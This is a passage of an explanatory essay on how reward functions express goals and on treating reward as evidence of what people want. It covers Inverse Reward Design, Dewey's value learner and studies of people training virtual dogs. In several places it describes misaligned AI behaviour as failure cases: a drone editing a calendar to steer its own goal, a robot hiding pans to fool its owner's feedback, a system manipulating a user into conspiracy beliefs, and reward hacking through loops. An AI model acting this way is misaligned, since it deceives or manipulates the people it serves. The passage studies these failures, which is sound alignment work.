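Another remedy is to use more than one number. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the two-state task with a pair of rewards. In the sponge version, each use of the blue sponge earns 1 on the first scale and −1 on the second, and the totals must be at least 2 on the first and −8 on the second. With a discount of 0.9, never using blue fails because it gives 0 on the first scale, and always using it fails because it gives −10 on the second. Using it in only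 one room gives about 4.7 or 5.3 on the first scale, depending on the room, and the negative of that on the second, which meets both limits. Abel and Ho list eleven formal languages for goals and rate eight of them as more expressive than Markov reward. Markov reward remains popular partly because it is easy to use with standard planning and learning algorithms.

Abel and colleagues also wrote algorithms that find a suitable reward function whenever one exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm calculates how often the agent would visit each state under each acceptable policy, and under each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then searches for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and the others worse, by as wide a margin as possible. If the widest margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task. They ran this on 200 random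 tasks for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward function, and the share of such tasks rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that inexpressible tasks also occur outside specially constructed examples, at least in small environments.

They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them, so Alice needs to know which environment Bob will be in. This difficulty comes from defining the task by Bob's policies. Bowling and colleagues instead rank histories without mentioning any environment, so the same reward function represents the preferences wherever Bob is.

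### Incomparable values

Completeness may be the least plausible axiom. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues warn that expressing a goal as a Markov reward forces it to obey all five axioms, and they ask what common unit could measure both a walk on the beach and a breakfast. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives a harder case, a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without finding them equally good, which completeness rules out.

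If someone valued staying and moving exactly equally, an extra $50 for staying would make them prefer to stay. Many people would still have no preference, and no assignment of single numbers allows this, because if $u(\text{stay}) = u(\text{move})$, then staying with $50 more must have a higher utility than moving. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites experiments showing that people do have preferences like this, and concludes that utility functions are at best approximate representations of human preferences.

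Someone can choose without having a preference, so a robot's actions don't necessarily reveal a ranking, even though it has to do something. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the people who supply preference data for AI systems generally have to pick one of two options and cannot answer "incomparable". *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) adds that such data cannot reveal a person's values where no preference exists. A reward function that fits choices made in those cases records a ranking that nobody had. This matters much more when the robot's owner is deciding whether to emigrate than it does for sponges and pans.

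### A principal who changes their mind

The axioms also apply to one set of preferences at a time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user with health problems who tells an AI assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, but later asks it to forget this and order fast food. The earlier and later preferences could each satisfy all five axioms, yet they rank the same meal differently.

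Carroll and colleagues model this with a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's current state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Adding $\theta$ to the state to get a single reward function, as with the sponges, would still require somebody to decide which $\theta$ to use when scoring each event. In one example, a system can show a user conspiracy theories. The user initially rates this at −100 but, once drawn in, rates each further instance at +100. If each step is scored using the user's current $\theta$, the best policy over more than two steps is to turn the user into a conspiracy theorist. If every step is scored using the initial $\theta$, a user who starts out as a conspiracy theorist stays one.

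They compared eight ways of choosing and found that each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the system so cautious that it does nothing in many settings. They also noticed that the influence can seem welcome when the same mathematics is given a different story. This suggests to me that no further axiom about the structure of preferences will settle the choice, because we would still need to know which changes of mind are legitimate.

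### Getting the number to the agent

Even when all five axioms hold and the owner never changes their mind, the theorem only establishes that a suitable function $r$ exists. It doesn't cover how reward is physically delivered to the agent. When the goal is objective, Bowling and colleagues take for granted that the agent receives the designer's number unaltered. Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside the effect of reward on learning and consider only which policies a reward function makes best.

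When the mouse shorts the wire, we can tell from the encoding that the point the robot receives is wrong, but not how a robot that sees only the point could find that out.

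## Reward as evidence of what someone wants

On the evidential reading, a robot that receives a point can ask how much the point reveals about its owner's wishes. The robot cannot see the objective, $\theta$. It sees only the reward signal, $r$, and it needs a *likelihood* to connect the two: for each possible objective, the probability of each signal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each objective once the signal has arrived:

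$$P(\theta \mid r) \;\propto\; P(r \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Suppose the kitchen robot has thrown away the heirloom pan and then gets a point. Beforehand, it thought the owner was equally likely to care only about a clean kitchen or to also want to keep the pan. It assumes that the owner would press the button with a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, because even an annoyed owner sometimes keeps to the deal. The point raises the probability that the owner doesn't care about the pan to $0.45/(0.45+0.15) = 0.75$. But if the robot's camera shows a mouse shorting the wire, the point would have arrived whatever the owner wanted, and the probability stays at 0.5. If the robot can't see the wire but knows that mice short it one evening in five, the probability rises to about 0.68.

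The robot cannot get the likelihood from the points themselves. If it had swapped 0.9 and 0.3, it would have concluded from the same point that the owner probably wanted the pan.

Sometimes the agent has to look for evidence. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* defines a version of the problem in which the agent never perceives the reward directly but can estimate it by running an experiment, which may have drawbacks. For example, the robot might wake the owner to ask about the pan.

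### Dewey's value learner

AIXI is uncertain about which rewards will arrive. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a comparable agent that is uncertain about which utility function is the right one. *Value learning*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, quotes the proposal: designers give the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability distribution over them, instead of a single function fixed in advance. The agent scores each action $a$ by

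$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a complete history of what the agent does and observes. The first factor is the probability that this history follows if the agent takes action $a$. The inner sum is the history's average utility, with each candidate function $U$ weighted by its probability given the whole history.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that delivers sandwiches. Its correct utility function depends on whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose the drone assigns a probability of 0.6 to the customer being at home. Delivering the sandwich to the right place has a value of 1, and the delay from checking the customer's calendar reduces that value by 0.1. Flying straight to the house then has an expected value of 0.6, while checking first has an expected value of 0.9. The drone needs no separate instruction to gather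 information about its own goal, because the formula already assigns a higher value to doing so.

The formula doesn't specify $P(U \mid h)$, so the designers have to choose it, and they can get it wrong. If they treat any calendar entry as proof of where the customer is, the drone can write "home" in the calendar and take the shorter flight. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when agents of this kind have a reason to steer which values they learn, and described an "indifferent" agent that has none. A better likelihood would also help here, because it would not count an entry the drone wrote as evidence of where the customer is.

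### Inverse Reward Design

Dewey's formula allows anything to count as evidence. In *Inverse Reward Design*, the evidence is a complete reward function a designer has written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it a *proxy* because it stands in for a true reward function that the designer knows only implicitly.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tries out proxy reward functions on a training map of dirt and grass. The researchers assume that she is more likely to choose a proxy the better it makes the robot behave on that map, judged by what she truly wants.

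A route $\xi$ earns the reward $w^\top \phi(\xi)$. The list $\phi(\xi)$ describes the route's features, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and $w$ gives each feature a weight. With $w^*$ for Alice's true weights, $\tilde w$ for the proxy's weights and $\tilde M$ for the training map, the assumption becomes

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big]\Big)$$

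The expectation averages over the routes the robot would take on the training map if it followed the proxy. $\beta$ measures Alice's skill. At $\beta = 0$ she picks a proxy at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always picks one of the best.

Suppose the map has only two routes, a dirt track and a shortcut across the grass, and Alice chooses between two proxies. One penalises grass, so the robot takes the track. The other has no grass penalty, so the robot takes the shortcut. If Alice minds about the grass, the track is worth 1 to her and the shortcut 0. If she doesn't, the values are reversed. With $\beta = 2$, she chooses the grass penalty with probability $e^2/(e^2 + 1) \approx 0.88$ if she minds and 0.12 if she doesn't. If the robot starts at 50–50, finding a grass penalty in its reward function raises its probability that she minds to 0.88.

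The robot can apply the same reasoning to lava. The training map has none, so each route is worth the same to Alice whether she dreads lava or doesn't care about it. The proxy is therefore equally likely in either case, and reading it shouldn't change what the robot believes about lava. A robot that took the proxy literally would treat the missing penalty as a weight of zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with how people interpret speech. We take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Alice's leaving out the lava penalty has no such implication, because including it would have changed nothing she could see.

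Their likelihood therefore depends on where Alice tested. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* assumes instead that, given the true reward function, the proxy is independent of the environment. This assumption seems reasonable for a proxy inferred from people's choices between ready-made trajectories, but less so for one that an engineer adjusted until the robot drove well.

Turning the expression above into a probability takes a lot of computation, because the robot must compare Alice's proxy with every other proxy she could have written and work out the route each would have produced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In one, the robot compares Alice's proxy with a random sample of proxies. In the other, it infers the reward as if it had watched $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour that the proxy produces on the training map. The more skilled the robot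 assumes Alice is, the more demonstrations it imagines.

### From uncertainty to caution

Knowing that lava might be bad is not enough to keep the robot out of it. Suppose the robot thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10 to Alice, and a route across one square of lava saves time worth 1. On average the lava is worth 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives across, as a literal robot would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in their appendix that, in general, maximising expected reward across possible reward functions is the same as maximising their average, so it ignores the uncertainty.

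They therefore had the robot plan for the worst case. It samples weights from its updated beliefs and scores each route by the sampled weights least favourable to that route. The route across the lava now scores $1 - 10 = -9$, so the robot goes round the lava.

Adding a constant to a utility function normally makes no difference, but in worst-case planning it can change which action the robot chooses. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about the utility function, and action A is 3 better than action B on one and 1 worse on the other. If B counts as zero on both hypotheses, A's worst case is −1 and the robot chooses B. If A counts as zero, B's worst case is −3 and the robot chooses A. The robot's choice therefore depends on the reference point, which somebody has to pick. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the robot's starting position to zero, it tended to stay there when it was very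 unsure. They got the best results by setting zero at the average behaviour on the training map.

*Inverse Reward Design* tested the whole method under four conditions in Lavaland, a grid of squares. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

| Condition | What the robot senses | Where the proxy goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | an indicator for each terrain, including lava | training never tested the weight on lava |
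| Reward hacking | two sensors that agree during training | lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, none of which stands for lava | Alice fitted the proxy to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target |
| Classifier features | a label for each square: dirt, grass or target | the classifier has to give lava one of the three labels |

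In the first two conditions, the experimenters drew the proxy at random. In the other two, Alice's intended scores were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The experimenters measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. In the first two conditions, the robot that treated the proxy as evidence touched lava less often than the literal robot, and the result was much the same with raw observations. Both robots had much more difficulty with classifier features. The literal robot often encountered lava squares labelled "target", and the other robot had to reason about terrain that the classifier had mislabelled.

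The experiment compared a robot that used both inference and worst-case planning with one that used neither, so the measured gain can only be attributed to the combination. In a preliminary comparison, taking the worst case separately at each step, instead of once for the whole route, made the robot substantially more reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because a small sample of weights is more likely to include one set that rates lava as bad than one that is suitably pessimistic about every terrain. If the robot has no prior leaning about lava, as in the example with −10 and +10, all of the avoidance comes from planning for the worst. Inference determines where to apply that caution, so the robot isn't equally cautious about dirt.

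Inference can also help without a cautious planner, as long as the tests covered the relevant features. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked 30 people to write reward functions for grid worlds and 60 to write them for a simulated robot arm. Each grid world lacked some features, but the set as a whole covered more. The planner maximised average reward. In the grid worlds, treating a single hand-written reward function as evidence, instead of obeying it, reduced *regret*, the amount of true reward lost on new maps. Writing a separate reward function for each map and combining them as evidence reduced it further. Across both studies, the separate method took 51.4% less time than the usual one and led to 69.8% less regret. However, the experimenters showed participants a path to copy, so the studies tested how well people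 can put a given aim into numbers, which is easier than working out what they want.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that plans for the worst case will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to solve this problem. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) built a method for asking such questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, Alice is shopping for flights and would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks a $7 nonstop flight, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The program then asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would make it buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her choice of the second shows that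 she would pay more than the $2 difference to avoid flying overnight.

In simulations, small questions of this kind led to better choices than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. They didn't solve the lava problem because, as Mindermann and colleagues concede, no answer can reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also starts from the designer's proxy, but corrects it directly. People compare the behavior of an agent trained on the proxy with that of a reference policy, and the method changes the reward only where the proxy scored a step too highly.

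### When the likelihood is wrong

The simulated Alice in the flight experiments answered according to the same formula that the program used to interpret her, but real designers might not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their formula treats errors as random and independent, whereas people may repeatedly make the same mistake.

Mindermann and colleagues also tested the program with the assumption that Alice's reward was a simple weighted sum of features, when in fact the features interacted. The program's uncertainty became very low, but it still chose badly on new problems. It had eliminated most of the candidate rewards, but the true reward had never been among them.

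*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a theorem about a more specific mistake. A learner sees a person compare pairs of steps from the same starting state and assumes that the person is comparing immediate rewards. In fact the person is comparing how well things will go in the long run. Then, for any states $s$ and $s'$ that the comparisons connect, the best-fitting reward function $\hat r$ satisfies

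$$\hat r(s) - \hat r(s') = V(s) - V(s')$$

where $V$ is the true long-run value. In the kitchen, a clear drain earns nothing in itself but might be worth five extra points in clean evenings later on. An owner who prefers clearing the drain for that reason would teach the robot that a clear drain is itself worth five points more than a blocked one. The robot might then leave the kitchen dirty to keep grease out of the drain. The owner answered honestly, and further answers of the same kind would only confirm the error.

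### Evidence of the agent's own value

De Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, applies the evidential reading to people and other animals. In the May 2026 talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx asks what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in us.

In the standard model, reward both corrects the agent's estimates and is their target. De Font-Reaulx illustrates the first role with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, the mouse corrects its estimate $V(s)$ of how good the sound is by

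$$\delta = [\,r + V(s')\,] - V(s)$$

where $s'$ is the situation after the sound. If both estimates start at 0 and the cheese gives a reward of 1, then $\delta = 1$, and the sound now predicts something good.

Reward can be what teaches an animal or what the animal ultimately pursues, and these two roles seem to need different things. A teaching signal should be simple and innate, like the taste of cheese, but what an animal ultimately pursues may be neither. If people ultimately pursue just the innate signal, then science and love are only means of getting more of it. Alternatively, reward could be the achievement of one's goals. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, discuss theories of this kind, in which animals track their current and desired internal states. De Font-Reaulx objects that people learn new goals, such as proving a famous conjecture, and that this learning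 already requires a target.

De Font-Reaulx gives the signal only the teaching role, whereas the constitutive reading gives it both roles. On this account, the agent pursues *basic value*, a quantity that its mind represents and tries to estimate. De Font-Reaulx compares this to seeing. Light on the retina updates our sense of how far away an object is, but that sense is not about the retina. Philosophers had already drawn a similar parallel for desire. McCormack (2023) uses the name "perceptualism" for the view that desiring to do something represents doing it as good, much as perception represents things.

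*We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* gives an example of treating reward as evidence. Someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them. The diner then learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgust, and lowers their estimate of how much they value the dish. Later they realize that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths, which would produce the disgust whatever they valued, so they raise the estimate again. Some of the disgust may remain, as an optical illusion does after we have measured the lines.

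De Font-Reaulx's formal version adds a hidden parameter $\theta$ to the decision problem. This parameter fixes the basic value $u_\theta(s, a, s')$ of each step, and the agent receives an observation $o$ whose probability depends on $\theta$. The standard model is the special case in which the observation always equals the basic value. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which de Font-Reaulx cites as a precedent, has a similar structure, but the hidden part is a person's objective.

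An agent of this kind doesn't have to use Bayes' rule. It can put $o$ in place of $r$ in the temporal-difference formula, and its estimates will still converge on the right values if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,o \mid s, a, s'\,] = u_{\theta^*}(s, a, s')$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter. The signal may be noisy but must be right on average for every kind of step. (The result also requires the agent to keep a separate estimate for each state.) If a healthy meal has a basic value of 1 and gives a signal of 0 or 2 with equal probability, the estimates settle at 1. If a doughnut has a basic value of −1 and always gives a signal of 2, they settle at 2, however many doughnuts the agent eats. De Font-Reaulx gives the same kind of failure case, in which the true parameter favours healthy eating and the signal tracks sugar.

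When the condition holds, the same learning program works under either reading. The readings differ once the agent can learn where its signals come from. An agent that knew sugar added 3 to the signal could subtract the 3, and in de Font-Reaulx's example a person wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without tasting anything. Such a correction makes no sense on the constitutive reading, because the signal doesn't measure anything beyond itself and so can't be inaccurate.

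### Whose value

De Font-Reaulx treats reward as evidence of what is valuable for the agent that receives it, whereas *Inverse Reward Design* treats it as evidence of what somebody else wants.

The convergence result applies to both, since the mathematics is the same whoever's value $\theta$ describes. But its condition is hard to meet when the signal comes from a person who can be fooled. If the robot hides the pans in the oven every evening and the owner rarely looks there, the points are too high on average, and the robot would learn from the ordinary update that hiding pans is good. A Bayesian robot could account for what the owner can see if someone had built this into its likelihood.

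The reasons for trusting the signal are different too. In *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx suggests that evolution has plausibly tuned our minds to interpret these signals in ways that steer us towards what is good for us. A new robot has no such history. But Alice chose her proxy for its effects on a particular map, so the robot can reason about what she would have written otherwise. Nobody chose the taste of sugar for its effects. Even so, a taste that served our ancestors when sugar was scarce may guide us as poorly around doughnuts as Alice's proxy guides the robot around lava.

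The biggest difference is in motivation. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value as what the agent pursues, so evidence about it motivates the agent automatically, but evidence of Alice's wishes motivates a robot only if its designers have made those wishes its target. A burglar, for example, can be an excellent judge of what a homeowner values without caring about the homeowner's wishes. De Font-Reaulx's inference that a rational agent would not wirehead, because it would only be misleading itself, also depends on defining basic value as what the agent pursues.

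### What the evidence is evidence of

All of this assumes that the signals are evidence of something that exists apart from them. A retinal image can mislead us about a tree because there is a tree. If an owner has no settled preference between two options, or a person has no basic value apart from their urges, it is unclear what a misleading reward would misrepresent.

De Font-Reaulx replies that to count as basic value, a quantity need only regulate motivation in proportion to its size. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Kurt, who optimises for holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does by his estimates of how holy things are, even if nothing is holy. De Font-Reaulx treats whether anything makes such estimates accurate as a separate question.

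*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* tries to answer that further question. Its example is a television showing a computer-generated object, a "squirgle", that exists nowhere else. Viewers can still discover a feathery patch on it that they had overlooked. If half the screen turns blue, they will attribute the change to the television, not the squirgle. The squirgle is real to the extent that a single object accounts compactly for the pictures. Likewise, a person's values are real to the extent that some consistent valuation accounts compactly for the reward signals in their brain. The post accepts that this is an empirical claim and that the sceptic would be right if no such valuation existed. It also credits Hutter and Everitt with value reinforcement learning, an idealised model of a learner that uses reward as evidence about values.

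A reader of the post raised a harder case. Suppose you lose all your reward signals and get a device for programming new ones. You would presumably use your values to choose the new rewards, so your values can't consist only of what the rewards show. The reply compares this to restoring a wiped database from a cached copy, where the database is still the usual source of truth. This explains how someone could carry on after an accident, but it is less convincing for someone who deliberately programs rewards unlike the old ones, because the new signals would reflect that choice rather than a value the person already had.

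Neither reply helps as much with a robot that is trying to learn what other people want. Kurt's case shows that an agent can pursue something that doesn't exist, and a robot looking for its owner's preference may be doing the same. The test of compactness is more useful, because it can fail. Suppose the robot is learning from the three flatmates whose majority preferences run in a circle, and it assumes that the votes reflect one shared ranking, with a 10% chance of error in each vote. After one round, three of the six possible rankings have a probability of 0.3 each, and as the flatmates repeat their votes, each of the three approaches one third. The robot would take this for ordinary uncertainty and might keep asking forever. To find out that the flatmates have no shared ranking, it would have to include that possibility among its hypotheses from the start.

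## How people use reward to tell a learner something

What a statement means depends on who says it, who hears it and the context. "Nice work" is praise when said to a beginner and sarcasm when said to a waiter who has just dropped a tray. If people use reward in the same way, a learner that only adds up its points will misunderstand them. A learner that treats points as evidence also needs to know how people give them, because its likelihood describes how they do so. Researchers have studied how people give reward by asking them to train simulated dogs.

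### Points for a virtual dog

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, recruited 741 people online for seven studies. The learner was a virtual dog in the first six and a virtual child in the last. The dog starts in the bottom left corner of a grid of nine tiles and should reach the house in the top right corner by going two tiles up and two tiles right, avoiding the other four tiles, which are garden. After each step the trainer gives a response ranging from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats.

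The researchers compared two kinds of learner that a trainer might have in mind. A reward-maximising learner treats each response as a payoff and looks for the behaviour with the highest discounted total. An action-signalling learner treats each response as a comment on whether the step was correct. It assigns a probability to every policy $\pi$ that the trainer might be trying to teach, and updates it by

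$$P(\pi \mid f_1, \dots, f_t) \;\propto\; P(\pi) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi)$$

where $f_i$ is the response to action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. In the simplest version, trainers reward steps that match $\pi$ and punish steps that don't.

Feedback that suits an action-signalling dog can mislead a reward-maximising one. Suppose the trainer gives 1 point for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one. Walking straight home earns 4 points and ends the day. But the dog can walk up, up and right along the path for 3 points, go down through the garden for −2, and step left onto the starting tile for 1 more, since leaving the garden is correct. This lap earns 2 points. If the day lasts ten steps, a lap followed by the walk home earns 6 points. With no time limit and little discounting, the dog does best by repeating the lap and never going home.

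In the first study, trainers responded to every possible step separately and also said which mixtures of punishment and reward they thought a dog would find worthwhile. Judged by those answers, 36 of 39 trainers had created at least one loop that a dog would find worth repeating. The lap through the garden earned 1.2 on average, on a scale where the strongest response counts as 1. In the next study, half the trainers could give only physical responses, such as a shock or a biscuit, and half could give only verbal ones. In the physical group 36 of 40 created loops, compared with 35 of 40 in the verbal group, so people seem to use physical rewards much as they use praise.

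In the last three studies, 540 people trained both action-signalling and reward-maximising learning programs. They taught all of them to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners consistently finished the task. The trainers did not cut the points for intermediate steps any further, even when a reward-maximising learner kept collecting them. A simulated trainer that gave a large reward for entering the house, and none for the steps before it, succeeded with every program, including the reward-maximising ones.

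Trainers reduced their rewards as a dog improved. In one study, after a dog had behaved perfectly for seven days, the reward for a lap was no longer reliably above zero, though trainers still rewarded steps along the path.

The loops are strong evidence that people don't teach as if the learner were a far-sighted reward maximiser, but people might still have a short-sighted one in mind. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that one version of the action-signalling learner is equivalent to Q-learning, a standard reward-maximising algorithm, with a discount factor of zero. Such a learner considers only the next response, so it wouldn't go round a loop to collect points later. In the paper's experiment, which recruited 791 people, trainers did better with Q-learners that had a small discount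 factor.

The loops therefore can't show whether trainers think they are informing the dog or just rewarding a dog that never looks ahead. Research on punishment supports the first explanation. According to *Punishment*, people expect a punishment that communicates something but leaves the recipient no worse off to work as well as one that does leave them worse off. A learner that cared only about payoffs would have no reason to respond to the first kind of punishment.

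### The same step, praised and punished

Trainers also judge the same step differently depending on what the learner did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, told each trainer that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing green tiles. For two rounds, bad dogs walked straight across the green, alright dogs took an unnecessarily long route around it, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the long route. On a scale from −50 to 50, trainers of bad dogs gave the first step of that round an average of 9.8, trainers of alright dogs gave it −18.3, and trainers of good dogs gave it −10.8.

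A fixed reward function $R(s, a, s')$ cannot produce these numbers. All the dogs left the same tile by the same step and arrived at the same tile, so the function has to return the same value for each of them. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that feedback is closer to the *advantage* of an action,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of $\pi$ from state $s$. Suppose a dirty kitchen is worth 0 to the owner, wiped counters are worth 5 and a full scrub is worth 10. If the robot normally does nothing, wiping the counters has an advantage of 5 and the owner praises it. If the robot normally scrubs, wiping has an advantage of −5 and the owner complains.

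The data fit this formula only roughly. An alright dog that goes the long way round again has an advantage of zero, but its trainers gave it the lowest average score. The experiment is stronger evidence that feedback depends on past behaviour than it is for the formula.

As with the sponges, a modeller could add the learner's past behaviour to the state. But a robot that accumulated the resulting rewards would gain little by working. Whether it scrubs every night or idles every night, its usual action has an advantage of zero, so it ends the year with no points. The feedback is therefore useful only as advice about which way to change its behaviour.

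MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, an algorithm that uses feedback in this way. Positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. One of them used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave suboptimally even when trainers report advantages, and proved that a modified version converges.

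### Feedback as a judgement

An earlier algorithm, TAMER, also treats human feedback as a judgement and not as a payoff to accumulate. Knox and Stone, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed it for trainers who know the task but may not know how to program. People take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so when decisions come quickly TAMER divides each piece of feedback among the actions of the preceding moments. From these it learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts how the trainer would respond to action $a$ in state $s$. It then chooses

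$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s, a')$$

This formula does not add up future feedback. In TAMER, the trainer does the looking ahead, presumably praising a step because of where it leads. On the last tile before the house, a TAMER dog expects praise for going in and scolding for turning back, so it goes in. It does not consider the points it could earn on another lap.

TAMER assumes that the same action should always get the same feedback, and MacGlashan and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They used many rewards in quick succession to train a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and they also trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it drove off. The single reward was so much smaller than the earlier bursts that the robot's estimate for staying still fell below its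 estimate for driving forward.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) mentions another approach that treats feedback as a label for whether an action was optimal. A learner therefore can't tell from the number alone whether a trainer's "+1" means that the action deserves one point, that it was the right action, or that it was better than usual.

### Feedback as a choice

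A learner can work out more if it considers what else the person could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behaviour as choices that reveal an objective. The learner needs to know the set of options $C$ and a *grounding* $\psi$, which says what robot behaviour each option stands for. The likelihood of choosing option $c$ is then

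$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

where $r$ is a candidate for the person's true reward function and $\beta$ measures the person's skill at choosing, as in *Inverse Reward Design*, the special case in which the options are reward functions to write down.

| What the person does | The alternative | What the learner compares |
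|---|---|---|
| Prefers one of two routes | Preferring the other | The two routes |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushing it differently | The planned movement, bent in each possible way |
| Writes a reward function | Writing a different one | The behaviour each function produces in training |
| Switches the robot off | Doing nothing | Stopping here and carrying on as planned |
| Punishes the robot | Rewarding it | What the person expected and what the robot did |

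Suppose the owner switches the kitchen robot off as it carries the heirloom pan to the bin. Stopping is worth 0. Binning the pan is worth −1 if the owner wants to keep it and 1 if the owner wants it gone. With $\beta = 1$, the probability that the owner switches the robot off is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$ in the first case and 0.27 in the second. A robot that started at 50–50 should now be 73% confident that the owner wants to keep the pan.

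The last row of the table shows how a person's feedback can change while their objective stays fixed. An owner who expected the robot to do nothing will probably reward it for wiping the counters, while an owner who expected a full scrub will probably punish it for the same work, even if both value clean counters equally. The robot can interpret the response only if it knows what the owner expected.

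People also reveal preferences without trying to communicate. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a spotless carpet beside a paved path suggests that people have been avoiding the carpet. The type of feedback can also be informative, since an owner who switches a robot off has chosen that over merely correcting it.

All these inferences depend on the robot knowing what options the person had. If it assumes that a sleeping owner could have switched it off, it will count the owner's inaction as approval. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

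### Instructions and descriptions

"Don't throw that pan away" tells the robot what to do with one pan. "I want to keep everything I inherited" tells it what the owner values, and also covers the clock in the hall. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, distinguish *instructions*, which give part of a policy, from *descriptions*, which give part of the reward function. Which is better depends on how long the listener will have to manage alone. If the listener will make $H$ decisions and the speaker can see only the situation for the first, the value of an utterance $u$ per decision is

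$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{now}}(u) + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{later}}(u)$$

Suppose an instruction is worth 2 for the first decision and nothing after that, while a description is worth 1 for every decision. The instruction is better if there is only one decision. Over two decisions they are equal, and over three the description is better, averaging 1 per decision to the instruction's 0.67.

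In simulations, Sumers and colleagues had a speaker guide a listener who was picking mushrooms. The speaker gave advice about the best mushroom in view when the horizon was short, but explained what green mushrooms are worth when it was long. That explanation made no difference to the listener's first choice but helped most with later ones.

This distinction helps to explain the circling dogs. Most trainers who reward a step along the path probably mean something like an instruction to go that way from that tile. A reward-maximising dog treats the same biscuit as a description of how valuable the step is in itself, which makes the step worth repeating.

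### What a reward function leaves out

A designer who writes out a whole reward function gives a very long description, but it will still have gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward function to a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't mention rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop, even though it looks complete. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, and they have long considered such contracts impossible in practice.

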